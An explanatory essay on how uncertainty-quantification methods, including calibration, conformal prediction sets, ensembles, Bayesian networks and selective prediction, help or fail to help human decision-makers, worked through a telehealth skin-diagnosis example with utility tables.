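# Conformal Prediction and Other Ways of Quantifying Uncertainty: Comparing Their Value to Human Decision-Makers

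## What does a prediction's uncertainty tell a person who has to decide?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with how unsure a model's prediction is. Its output can be a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain, or a range, as in an economic forecast. A diagnostic program may return two possible diseases instead of one, or return nothing and leave the case to a doctor. Conformal prediction, a framework that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, produces sets of possible answers, like the two diseases. It uses held-out labelled cases to turn a model's scores into sets that contain the true answer at a chosen average rate. Much of its appeal comes from a proof that this rate holds for any model, however poor. It is much less settled whether the sets help people decide better than a plain probability would.

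Discussions of uncertainty often fail to distinguish how a method estimates it, how people see the estimate, and what guarantees the estimate has. The same neural network can produce a percentage or a list of labels, and a guarantee for the list does not apply to the percentage.

### Scores that look like probabilities

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a telehealth doctor who looks at patients' photographs of skin conditions with help from a computer vision model. Suppose the model distinguishes only three conditions, A, B and C, and for one patient it gives 0.60 to A, 0.35 to B and 0.05 to C.

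These numbers are softmax scores. The last layer of a neural network produces one unbounded number z for each class, and the softmax function rescales them:

score of class i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_k))

Raw outputs of 2.5, 1.95 and 0 give the doctor's three numbers, after rounding. The division makes the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but it does not ensure that 60% of the patients who score 0.60 for condition A have it.

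That further property is calibration, which means that events given probability p happen in a share p of such cases. Calibration is a property of groups of cases. In a clinic where 60% of patients have A, 35% have B and 5% have C, a model that gave every patient those three probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but would not help distinguish one patient from another.

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by the score of the top label, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For example, if a bin holds 100 predictions with an average score of 0.90 and 80 of them are correct, its gap is 0.10.

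*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the errors in a network's scores to its training objective. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, compares the scores with a label of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, so training pushes scores towards 1 without allowing for predictions that will turn out wrong. Large networks can also memorise their training data, which is the usual explanation for overconfidence but can't be the only one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work showing that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters. The review also reports that the piecewise-linear units common in modern networks lead to overconfidence far from the training data.

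It is no longer safe to assume that models are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, and found the newer ones underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower calibration error, 0.038.

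Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. It divides the raw outputs by one constant, which developers fit on held-out cases. Dividing the raw outputs behind the doctor's probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 by 2 would change those probabilities to 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14, keeping their order. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016, and recalibration worked about as well on a set of 10,015 skin images. The benefit generally shrank as the images became less like those used for fitting, although two of the older networks still gained from recalibration on a set of photographs chosen to be hard to classify. On heavily corrupted photographs, the correction left EVA, another of the newer networks, worse calibrated than it was without it.

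So the doctor can't tell from 0.60 alone how often such patients have A. She would need to know how the model's scores have compared with outcomes for patients like hers.

### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction works whether or not the scores are calibrated. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some labelled cases not used in training. The following example uses nine such cases.

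1. For each of the nine past patients, take the softmax score that the model gave to the true condition and subtract it from 1. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe this as the canonical choice of score for classification. It is high when the model gave the truth little weight. Sorted, the nine results are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
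2. Choose the coverage, here 80%. Multiply it by the number of calibration cases plus one, and round up if necessary: 0.80 × 10 = 8.
3. Take the 8th smallest score, 0.70, as the threshold.
4. For the new patient, compute the same score for every possible label. A gets 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, B gets 0.65 and C gets 0.95. Keep every label at or below 0.70, which means every label with a softmax score of at least 0.30.

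The prediction set is {A, B}. Other coverage targets, with the same nine cases and the same patient, give these sets:

| Target coverage | Rank of the score used | Threshold | Lowest softmax score admitted | Set for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5th | 0.30 | 0.70 | empty |
| 70% | 7th | 0.55 | 0.45 | {A} |
| 80% | 8th | 0.70 | 0.30 | {A, B} |
| 90% | 9th | 0.90 | 0.10 | {A, B} |
| 95% | 10th (there is none) | none | 0 | {A, B, C} |

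At the 95% level, the rule requires a tenth score, but there are only nine cases, so the method returns the full list.

The guarantee requires one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the nine calibration cases and the new patient are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent random draws from one population satisfy it. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof in a few lines. Under exchangeability, the new patient's true-label score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 10th among the ten scores, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being one of the lowest eight. When it is, at most seven of the old scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 8th smallest of them, which is the threshold. The set then includes the true label, and ties can only raise the rate at which this happens.

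This argument holds for any model and any choice of score. A bad model gets the same coverage, but with larger sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) still calls the score function the most important decision in practice, because a poor one can make the sets too large to be useful.

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which easily fails in hospitals. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Four of the five met the target on test patients from the original dataset. On a cohort from a different hospital database, chosen as a stress test, coverage fell by 57 to 76 percentage points. Coverage for the random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, fell from 96.7% to about 21%.

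A change in the mix of labels can make conformal prediction miss its coverage target, even if the images look no different. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) showed this with tissue images from the same clinics. A disease that is more common in one region than in another could have the same effect. Images from new clinics also broke the coverage guarantee. Recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images restored it, but this remedy requires every new site to supply its own labelled cases.

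### What the 80% refers to

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. That share is an average over patients and possible calibration sets, but the doctor has only one calibration set.

With nine calibration cases, the difference is large. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, when cases are independent and no scores are tied, the long-run coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(8, 2). Its mean is 80%, as the guarantee requires, but its standard deviation is 12 percentage points. About one calibration set in five therefore gives the doctor coverage below 70%, which lasts until someone recalibrates the model. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

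Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested how coverage varies between calibration sets, using images of colon tissue and a coverage target of 90%. When they calibrated on ten images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the theory predicts. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared. They object that people cite the guarantee as valid for calibration sets of any size. The claim is true, but it misleads anyone who calibrates once and then uses the model for a year.

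Coverage averaged over all patients can hide differences between conditions. In the skin images that Mehrtens and colleagues used, which showed seven conditions, overall coverage met its target. But the sets contained the true label more often than the target rate for ordinary moles, and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. A doctor would want higher coverage for those conditions than for moles. Coverage also varied with the size of the set, so a doctor can't assume that the overall rate applies to patients who got a two-label set.

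She would like conditional coverage, meaning coverage that holds for a particular group or, ideally, for a particular patient. Developers can achieve this for a modest number of groups fixed in advance by computing a separate threshold for each. Every group must have enough labelled cases, which are hard to get for rare diseases.

Without further assumptions, no method can give an informative guarantee for each individual patient. Suppose that features vary continuously, so that no two patients are exactly alike, and that a method guarantees 80% coverage for each patient whatever the population. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such a method must include every possible label, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 80%. It is then no more informative than ignoring the patient and returning the full list of labels four times in five and an empty list otherwise. The proof uses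 a second population, almost identical to the real one, in which a tiny fraction of members share this patient's exact features and all have some arbitrary label. A finite sample would probably contain none of these members, so a method whose guarantee holds in both populations must include that label at least 80% of the time. The same argument applies to every other label.

"80% coverage" therefore doesn't mean that this patient has an 80% chance of having A or B. In the table, the set {A, B} appears at both 80% and 90%, and the patient's chance of having one of the two conditions can't be both. The set at 50% is empty, so it has no chance of containing the answer. If the softmax scores happened to be calibrated, the probability for {A, B} would be 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95, which is neither 80% nor 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe these sets as "personalized"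 measures of uncertainty. They compare this mistake to the common one of reading a 95% confidence interval as a statement about the particular interval at hand.

### Uncertainty that more data would remove

The doctor might also ask why the model is unsure. The usual answer distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data would not remove it. For example, two patients can send in indistinguishable photographs and have different conditions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The training images may have included very few cases of B, for instance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as the part that more pertinent data or a better-specified model can reduce.

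Either source could produce scores of 0.60 and 0.35, or the set {A, B}. Bayesian and ensemble methods are meant to separate the two sources by measuring how much several plausible models disagree.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) treats uncertainty as reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more cases, additional measurements or a richer class of models. A biopsy could settle a case that a photograph leaves open, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for someone restricted to photographs.

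*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) goes further, with a small counterexample. A hidden coin toss decides the labels in one region of the data, but all the training cases come from another region, where the labels don't depend on the coin. The uncertainty about the first region is lack of knowledge, since one observation from there would remove it completely, but no number of extra cases from the second region would reduce it. A hospital that keeps collecting images from its own patients may have the same problem with a patient from elsewhere. The two terms are still useful, provided that "more data" means data of the right kind.

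### From the prediction to the decision

Decision theory describes the doctor's problem in terms of an unknown state, the actions open to her, and a utility. The state here is the patient's true condition. The utility is a number that measures how good each action is when the patient has that condition. Hullman and colleagues use losses instead of utilities, which only reverses the sign.

Suppose that B is dangerous and the other two are not, and that she can either prescribe a cream or refer the patient to a specialist. On a scale from 0 to 100, with invented numbers, the utilities might be:

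| Action | If A | If B | If C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a cream | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Refer to a specialist | 80 | 90 | 80 |

If the three scores are calibrated and she knows nothing beyond them, the expected utility of the cream is 0.60 × 100 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 65, and that of referral is 48 + 31.5 + 4 = 83.5. She should refer the patient, even though the most likely condition, A, needs only the cream. If the patient turns out to have A, referral was still the right decision given what she knew, so counting correct diagnoses afterwards is a poor test of how well she decides.

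She cannot do the same calculation with the set {A, B}, because it does not include weights for A and B. She still has to choose one action, and neither the set nor its 80% coverage level determines which one.

Models with the same coverage can also differ greatly in how much they help. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a test for a single disease with 90% coverage. One model could name a single answer for 90% of patients, correctly for 80% and wrongly for 10%, and return "either" for the remaining 10%. Another could return "either" for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the rest. Both meet the target, but the second is worse than useless because it is wrong whenever it gives a single answer. A coverage guarantee describes how often sets contain the truth. How much the sets improve a doctor's decisions depends on her actions and utilities, which are not part of the guarantee.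 The open question is whether that improvement can be measured, and on a scale that would also fit a probability, a range, a verbal hedge or a refusal to predict.

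## What other methods are there, and what does each give the person?

So far, the telehealth doctor has seen one model's raw outputs in two forms, as softmax scores and as a conformal prediction set. Other methods correct the scores, or use several models instead of one and measure how much they disagree. Some return a range of numbers or probabilities, and some make no prediction when a case is too hard. Many of these methods can be combined, and conformal prediction can be applied on top of almost any of them.

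### Correcting the probabilities

Recalibration takes a trained model and some held-out labelled cases and returns corrected probabilities. The formula for temperature scaling is short:

corrected probabilities = softmax(z / T)

Here z is the list of raw outputs and T is a positive constant. Developers choose the T that minimizes the average of −ln p over the held-out cases, where p is the probability assigned to the true label. This penalty is 0.5 when p is 0.60 and 3.0 when p is 0.05. An overconfident model therefore does better with a T above 1, which flattens its probabilities, and an underconfident one with a T below 1.

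Temperature scaling adjusts every score with the same constant, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about moles and underconfident about melanoma. It has no guarantee comparable to conformal prediction's, because even with unlimited held-out data a single constant may be the wrong correction. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve from scores to observed frequencies, as long as the curve never falls. Both methods assume that new patients resemble the held-out ones.

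A score that is well calibrated over all patients can also be too high for one group and too low for another. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) uses the example of a hospital risk score that determines which patients get a follow-up visit. Suppose the score is too low for women, and the hospital raises women's scores until they are right on average. It then finds that scores for patients over 65 are 4 points too low and raises those as well. Correcting one group at a time fails here because the groups overlap. If half of the women are over 65, the second correction makes women's scores 2 points too high on average.

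Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. A typical algorithm searches for a group and a score level at which predictions and outcomes differ, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no sizeable gap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* cites a result that developers can turn a multicalibrated predictor into near-optimal decisions for many different loss functions. So the hospital doesn't have to decide before training how much worse a missed patient is than a wasted visit.

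Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of labelled cases needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the calibration error that the developers will tolerate, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. The steeper rate applies when the number of groups may grow as the tolerated error shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, the rate stays at 1/ε², so a hospital that cares about sex and two age bands avoids needing most of the extra data. Most existing methods also require someone to name the groups, but *MCGrad* (2025) presents an algorithm that doesn't, and tests it on public and production data.

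The doctor still sees one probability for each condition, but she has better grounds for using it to calculate expected utility.

### Averaging over many models

An ordinary neural network has one value for each of its weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over them. It starts from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule then gives more probability to weights that explain the training data well. The result is the posterior. To predict the outcome y for a new case x, the method averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

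p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_S)]

D is the training data, w the weights, and w₁ to w_S samples from the posterior. The left-hand side is the posterior predictive distribution, which gives the doctor one probability per condition, as before. The spread of the S separate predictions provides additional information.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reviews the usual approximations. Variational inference typically assumes that each weight follows its own normal distribution, and training adjusts the mean and variance of each, which doubles the number of parameters. In ordinary training, dropout switches off random units of the network to prevent memorisation. Dropout sampling leaves dropout on at prediction time, so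 running the same photograph through the network 20 times gives 20 slightly different predictions. The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and puts a normal distribution around its weights, narrow in directions where a small change would spoil the fit. To save computation, developers often apply it only to the last layer, which ignores any uncertainty about the features the earlier layers extract.

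If the prior, the model of the data and the approximation were all correct, the predictive distribution would contain the probabilities that the doctor needs. But Simeone and Romano point out that people often choose priors to keep the mathematics tractable, and that typical models of the data fail to capture outliers. The approximations add further error because most explore only the neighbourhood of one solution.

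Deep ensembles are cruder but usually work better. Developers train several networks, often five, from different random starting weights and average their predictions. The networks fit the training data about equally well, but their predictions can differ on unusual cases. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard in deep learning, though they cite evidence that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. No theorem gives the averaged prediction a guarantee comparable to that of conformal prediction.

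Having an ensemble's members share most of their weights saves money, but it can defeat the purpose, because agreement among models is evidence only if they had a real chance to disagree. Later work found that the members of BatchEnsemble, a popular design of this kind, make nearly identical predictions.

### What the disagreement adds

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats a model with a single predictive distribution as having no epistemic uncertainty, because such a model represents the distribution as exactly known. An ensemble can represent the difference between a well-supported 50% and a guess of 50%.

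Suppose that the only question is whether a patient has condition B, and that five models each give a probability. In one case all five give 0.5. In another they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 both times. The standard way to separate the two cases uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 when p reaches 0 or 1. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the five models' entropies, and the epistemic part is the rest. For the models that disagree, the entropies are 0.47, 0.88, 1, 0.88 and 0.47, so the aleatoric part is 0.74 bits.

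| Five predictions | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

A doctor who maximises expected utility using the average probability would choose the same treatment in both cases. The split is instead meant to help the doctor decide whether to collect more information of the kind the models lack.

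This split has been heavily criticized. A very large ensemble whose members spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 is one way to represent complete ignorance, yet only 0.28 bits of its 1 bit of total uncertainty count as epistemic. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that all of it should. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the members give a probability of 0 and half give 1. They conclude that this quantity, called mutual information, measures conflict more than ignorance.

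*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance instead, taking the average of p(1 − p) as the aleatoric part and the variance of p across models as the epistemic part. For the five models that disagree, these are 0.17 and 0.08, so the epistemic share rises from 26% to 32%. According to the paper, this version is preferable because it avoids formal faults of the entropy split. But it still classes only a third of the evenly spread ensemble's uncertainty as epistemic, so it will not satisfy anyone who shares the intuition about ignorance.

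Small ensembles also have an arithmetic problem. Suppose four models give a probability of 1 and the fifth gives 0.9. Total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic. For questions with two possible answers, a result proved in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) implies that no other five predictions with this total have a larger epistemic share. When the models are this confident, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part, whatever the real source of the uncertainty.

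This matters because larger networks tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. The larger networks were also more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images, so the falling share doesn't mean they were worse models. Adding more networks to the ensemble raised the share. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers another explanation for the decline, which is that a large network may already average over many smaller ones internally, leaving less disagreement between separately trained copies.

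*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. The aleatoric part is supposed to be the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, but the formula only estimates it from the current models, and the estimate can be far off. Five models might all give 0.5 because none has seen a case like this one, and the table would show 1 bit of pure randomness. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty as the loss a person expects from her best available action. This measure is the variance if the loss is squared error and the entropy if the loss is −ln p. People facing different decisions may therefore need different measures for the same prediction.

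The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is meaningful if the spread of predictions is itself calibrated. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) defines this kind of calibration and shows that, when it holds, the aleatoric estimate equals the average true randomness among all cases that the model treats alike. Training an ordinary ensemble does not ensure this calibration.

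A recent experiment suggests that splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts has limited practical value. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, classified the sleep stages of mice and rats from electrical recordings, some of which two experts had scored independently. Where the experts disagreed, the recording is presumably ambiguous, so the aleatoric part should identify those moments. It did not do so consistently better than the undivided entropy, and the epistemic part was generally less informative.

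### Ranges for numerical forecasts

A doctor may also want to know how many days a patient will take to recover. A Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution of recovery times for each patient. It assumes that the recovery times of any group of patients jointly follow a normal distribution. A function called the kernel gives the correlation between two patients' recovery times based on how similar the patients are.

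Suppose recovery times have a standard deviation of 10 days around a known average, and the only past patient took 10 days longer than average. If the kernel gives a new patient a correlation of 0.9 with that patient, the forecast is 9 days above average with a standard deviation of 4.4 days. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 day above average with a standard deviation of almost 10 days. The forecast becomes wider for patients unlike those in the data, as it should, but its width is only as reliable as the correlations the kernel assigns.

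Ensembles and dropout sampling can also give a standard deviation for a predicted number, but they estimate it from only a few predictions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which compares methods on neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, gives the relative error of this estimate as about 1/√(2(S − 1)) for S independent predictions from a normal distribution. The error is about 16% for 20 dropout passes and 35% for an ensemble of five, so small differences in the width of an ensemble's range mean little.

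Quantile regression estimates the ends of a range directly. To learn the 90th percentile, training applies a penalty of 0.9 for each day by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each day by which it falls short. The average penalty is lowest when one outcome in ten exceeds the forecast. A second model, trained for the 10th percentile, gives the other end. The range between them should contain 80% of outcomes, but it often doesn't for new patients because the models learned the percentiles from limited data.

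Conformalised quantile regression fixes this with the procedure that produced the doctor's prediction set. For each of nine held-out patients, developers record how many days the true recovery time lay outside the predicted range, using a negative number if it lay inside. For 80% coverage, they take the 8th smallest of these scores. If that score is 2 days, they extend each range by 2 days at both ends, so a forecast of 4 to 11 days becomes 2 to 13. The ranges can still differ in width from patient to patient, and they now have the marginal coverage guarantee.

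A single range can be a poor summary, though. Suppose patients recover after either about 2 days or about 20, with equal probability. The mean is 11 days and the standard deviation is about 9, so "11 ± 9 days" covers mostly days when nobody recovers. In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) favour the highest-density region, the smallest set of values that contains a chosen share of the probability. Here it would be two short ranges, around 2 days and around 20. They measure uncertainty by the total length of such regions, and this measure compared favourably with variance and entropy in their tests of which predictions to withhold.

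### Ranges of probabilities, and no answer at all

A developer could give the doctor the range of the five models' predictions instead of their average. The doctor would see "50%" if all five models predicted 50%, and "10% to 90%" if their predictions spanned that range. This is a simple credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. With more than two conditions, each distribution in the set gives a probability for every condition. Credal deep ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg also review, train each network to give an interval of probabilities rather than a single probability.

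A credal set can also be built directly from past cases with the same observation as the new one, as Simeone (2026) discusses in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. If 6 of 10 such patients had condition B, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0.26 to 0.88. If 600 of 1,000 did, it runs from about 0.57 to 0.63. If the cases are independent draws from the right population, the interval is guaranteed to contain the true share in 95% of repetitions. The range of five networks' predictions has no such guarantee, because all five can be wrong in the same direction.

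Evidential networks are designed to give similar information from a single model. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence, which is a non-negative number. In a common version, developers add 1 to each amount, then divide each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. Evidence of 0 for B and 0 against it gives a probability of 1/2, and evidence of 49 each way gives 50/100, which is also 1/2. The sums, 2 and 100, distinguish the two cases. The method takes little compute because it needs only one pass through one network.

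The weakness is that the training data has no labels for how much evidence there was. The scale depends on a penalty term that developers choose, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the basic method tends to be overconfident far from the training data. Some variants train on deliberately unfamiliar examples to correct this, but their success depends heavily on whether those examples resemble the ones that turn up later.

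Selective prediction either gives the person an answer or withholds it. Developers pick any of the uncertainty scores above, set a threshold, and withhold the prediction when the score exceeds it. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 cases, 7 of them among the 20 most uncertain cases. Withholding those 20 predictions leaves 3 errors in 80 answers, an error rate of 3.75%. The literature calls the share of cases answered "coverage", but "answer rate" is clearer because "coverage" means something else for prediction sets. Developers can also obtain a guarantee on the error rate among the answers by choosing the threshold on held-out cases, as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones.

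Selective prediction depends only on how a model ranks cases by uncertainty, so it is a different test from calibration. Sørensen and colleagues tested it on recordings from unfamiliar animals and laboratories. They measured, in effect, the error rate among answered cases, averaged over all possible answer rates. Deep ensembles lowered it from 0.054 to 0.027 for one network design and from 0.055 to 0.036 for another. Temperature scaling left it unchanged for both designs, because it hardly affects which cases look most uncertain.

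When the model withholds a prediction, the doctor still has to make the decision, but without the model's help. Simeone suggests accounting for this by either assigning a negative utility to abstaining or counting the utility of what the person who takes over does.

### One estimator, several displays

Gillis and Trappenberg organise their survey around the difference between a method that produces predictions and a measure that summarises the uncertainty in them. A person making a decision also needs to distinguish the guarantee from both.

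Suppose an ensemble's average probabilities for the telehealth patient are 0.60 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.05 for C. The clinic's software could show all three numbers, or only "probably A". It could also list the conditions from most to least probable until their total reaches 80%, which gives {A, B}. Or it could use the ensemble's probabilities as scores in split conformal prediction, which might also give {A, B}.

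The doctor would see the same two conditions under the same heading, "80% set", whichever method produced them. But the set made by adding up the ensemble's probabilities is only as reliable as those probabilities, while the conformal set keeps its marginal guarantee even if they are wrong.

Conformal prediction can give the same guarantee to very different estimators, such as a single network and an ensemble, even if they produce large sets for different patients. For numerical forecasts, developers can divide each error by the ensemble's standard deviation before choosing the threshold. The final ranges are then wider where the models disagree more, and marginal coverage still holds. The ensemble provides information about individual cases, which conformal prediction can only get from the underlying model, and conformal prediction adds the guarantee that the ensemble lacks.

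Goring and colleagues cite a proof by Caprio and colleagues that a classic conformal region is also the highest-density region of a credal set at the same level. So asking whether conformal prediction is better than a Bayesian method makes little sense unless the comparison specifies which estimator it uses, what people see, and which guarantee they can rely on. Any predictive distribution can be converted into a set, a range or a refusal, but not the other way around. A doctor who gets {A, B} can't recover the probabilities 0.60 and 0.35 from it.

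### Unfamiliar data and computing cost

Out-of-distribution cases are the hardest test for all of these estimators. Sørensen and colleagues trained nine Bayesian and ensemble methods on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice, then tested them on five other collections, which included recordings from mice with narcolepsy, from other laboratories, and from rats. The methods used two base network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better.

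| Method | U-Sleep, familiar data | U-Sleep, unfamiliar data | CNN-GRU, familiar data | CNN-GRU, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9.4 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| With temperature scaling | 9.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 | 21.0 |
| With last-layer Laplace | 9.4 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| SWAG | 6.9 | 19.8 | 6.9 | 19.5 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 7.0 | 16.2 | 7.3 | 18.7 |

The two corrections that required the least computation had almost no effect. The ensemble helped considerably, mainly on unfamiliar data and mainly for U-Sleep. Its scores on unfamiliar data were still more than twice as high as on familiar data, so averaging reduced the effect of the shift but did not remove it. SWAG, which continues a single training run and fits a normal distribution to the weights along the way, achieved more than half of the ensemble's improvement on unfamiliar data.

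These averages come from five fairly small collections, and results for the single U-Sleep networks varied a lot between training runs (24.2 ± 6.7, 95% interval). Rankings also depended on the network. One variational method was slightly worse than the single network for U-Sleep but about as good as the ensemble for CNN-GRU. I would not be surprised if the methods below the ensembles ranked differently on another medical task.

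Image classifiers show a similar pattern. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks, including reading mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue slides, and tested them on images from other scanners, places or staining procedures. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, whichever correction the developers applied. Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, also improved calibration. Ensembles of models built this way gave the best results overall.

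Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective remedy for single models was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the images used for recalibration, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration on shifted images but often worsened it on familiar ones. Both effects probably occur because the added photographs make the model less confident in general. With ensembles, the added photographs often made calibration worse. Ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging worked better on shifted images, while scaling after averaging tended to work better on familiar ones. The better choice for a hospital therefore depends on whether it is more worried about patients with shifted images or those with familiar ones.

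The methods also add work at different stages, though conformal prediction adds almost no computation. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, the dropout method needed one training run and 20 passes for every prediction, whereas the ensemble needed five training runs, five stored networks and five passes. The Gaussian process instead made training more complicated. Five training runs are practical for a small skin-image model, but even one takes a lot of computation for a very large model, so developers are interested in methods that need a single pass. Gillis and Trappenberg rate some of these close to deep ensembles, including a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process.

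Whichever method the clinic chooses, the doctor has to supply the utilities of her actions. The last column of the table lists what else she needs.

| Method | Output | Guarantee | Main assumption | What the person still has to supply, besides utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One probability per answer | None in general | One constant corrects the error, and new cases resemble the held-out ones | A check against outcomes in her own clinic |
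| Multicalibration | One probability per answer | Approximate calibration in every chosen group | Enough labelled cases from the same population | The groups that matter, unless the algorithm generates them |
| Bayesian neural network | Predictive distribution and the spread behind it | Correct probabilities only if all the assumptions hold | Suitable prior and data model, good approximation | A judgement on whether those assumptions are credible |
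| Deep ensemble | Average probabilities and the disagreement behind them | None | The networks disagree where they are likely to be wrong | A view on what disagreement should change |
| Gaussian process | Normal distribution for a number | Correct probabilities only if the kernel and noise model are right | Similar cases have similar outcomes | The part of the distribution that matters to her |
| Quantile regression | Range for a number | None alone; marginal coverage after conformal calibration | Enough data to learn the percentiles | A way to weigh values inside the range |
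| Credal set | Range of probabilities | Contains the true probabilities at a chosen rate, if built as a confidence region | Independent cases from the right population | A rule for when the probabilities favour different actions |
| Evidential network | Probabilities and an amount of evidence | None | Training gives the evidence a meaningful scale | A view on how much evidence is enough |
| Selective prediction | An answer or none | A limit on errors among the answers, if the threshold comes from suitable held-out cases | New cases resemble the held-out ones | A decision in every unanswered case |
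| Conformal prediction | Set or range | Marginal coverage | Exchangeability | A way to weigh the answers in the set |

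## How is the value of uncertainty information calculated?

Probabilities, sets, ranges and refusals have no common unit, but they can all affect a decision. If every action has a utility, an output's value is how much seeing it can raise the doctor's average utility.

### Counting correct answers

Research on AI-assisted decisions often uses a simpler measure, the share of people's final answers that are correct. Hullman and colleagues object to it for two reasons. First, outcomes involve chance, so a doctor who correctly judges melanoma to be the most likely condition gets no credit if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Second, some errors are worse than others, which is why referral was better than the cream in the earlier example.

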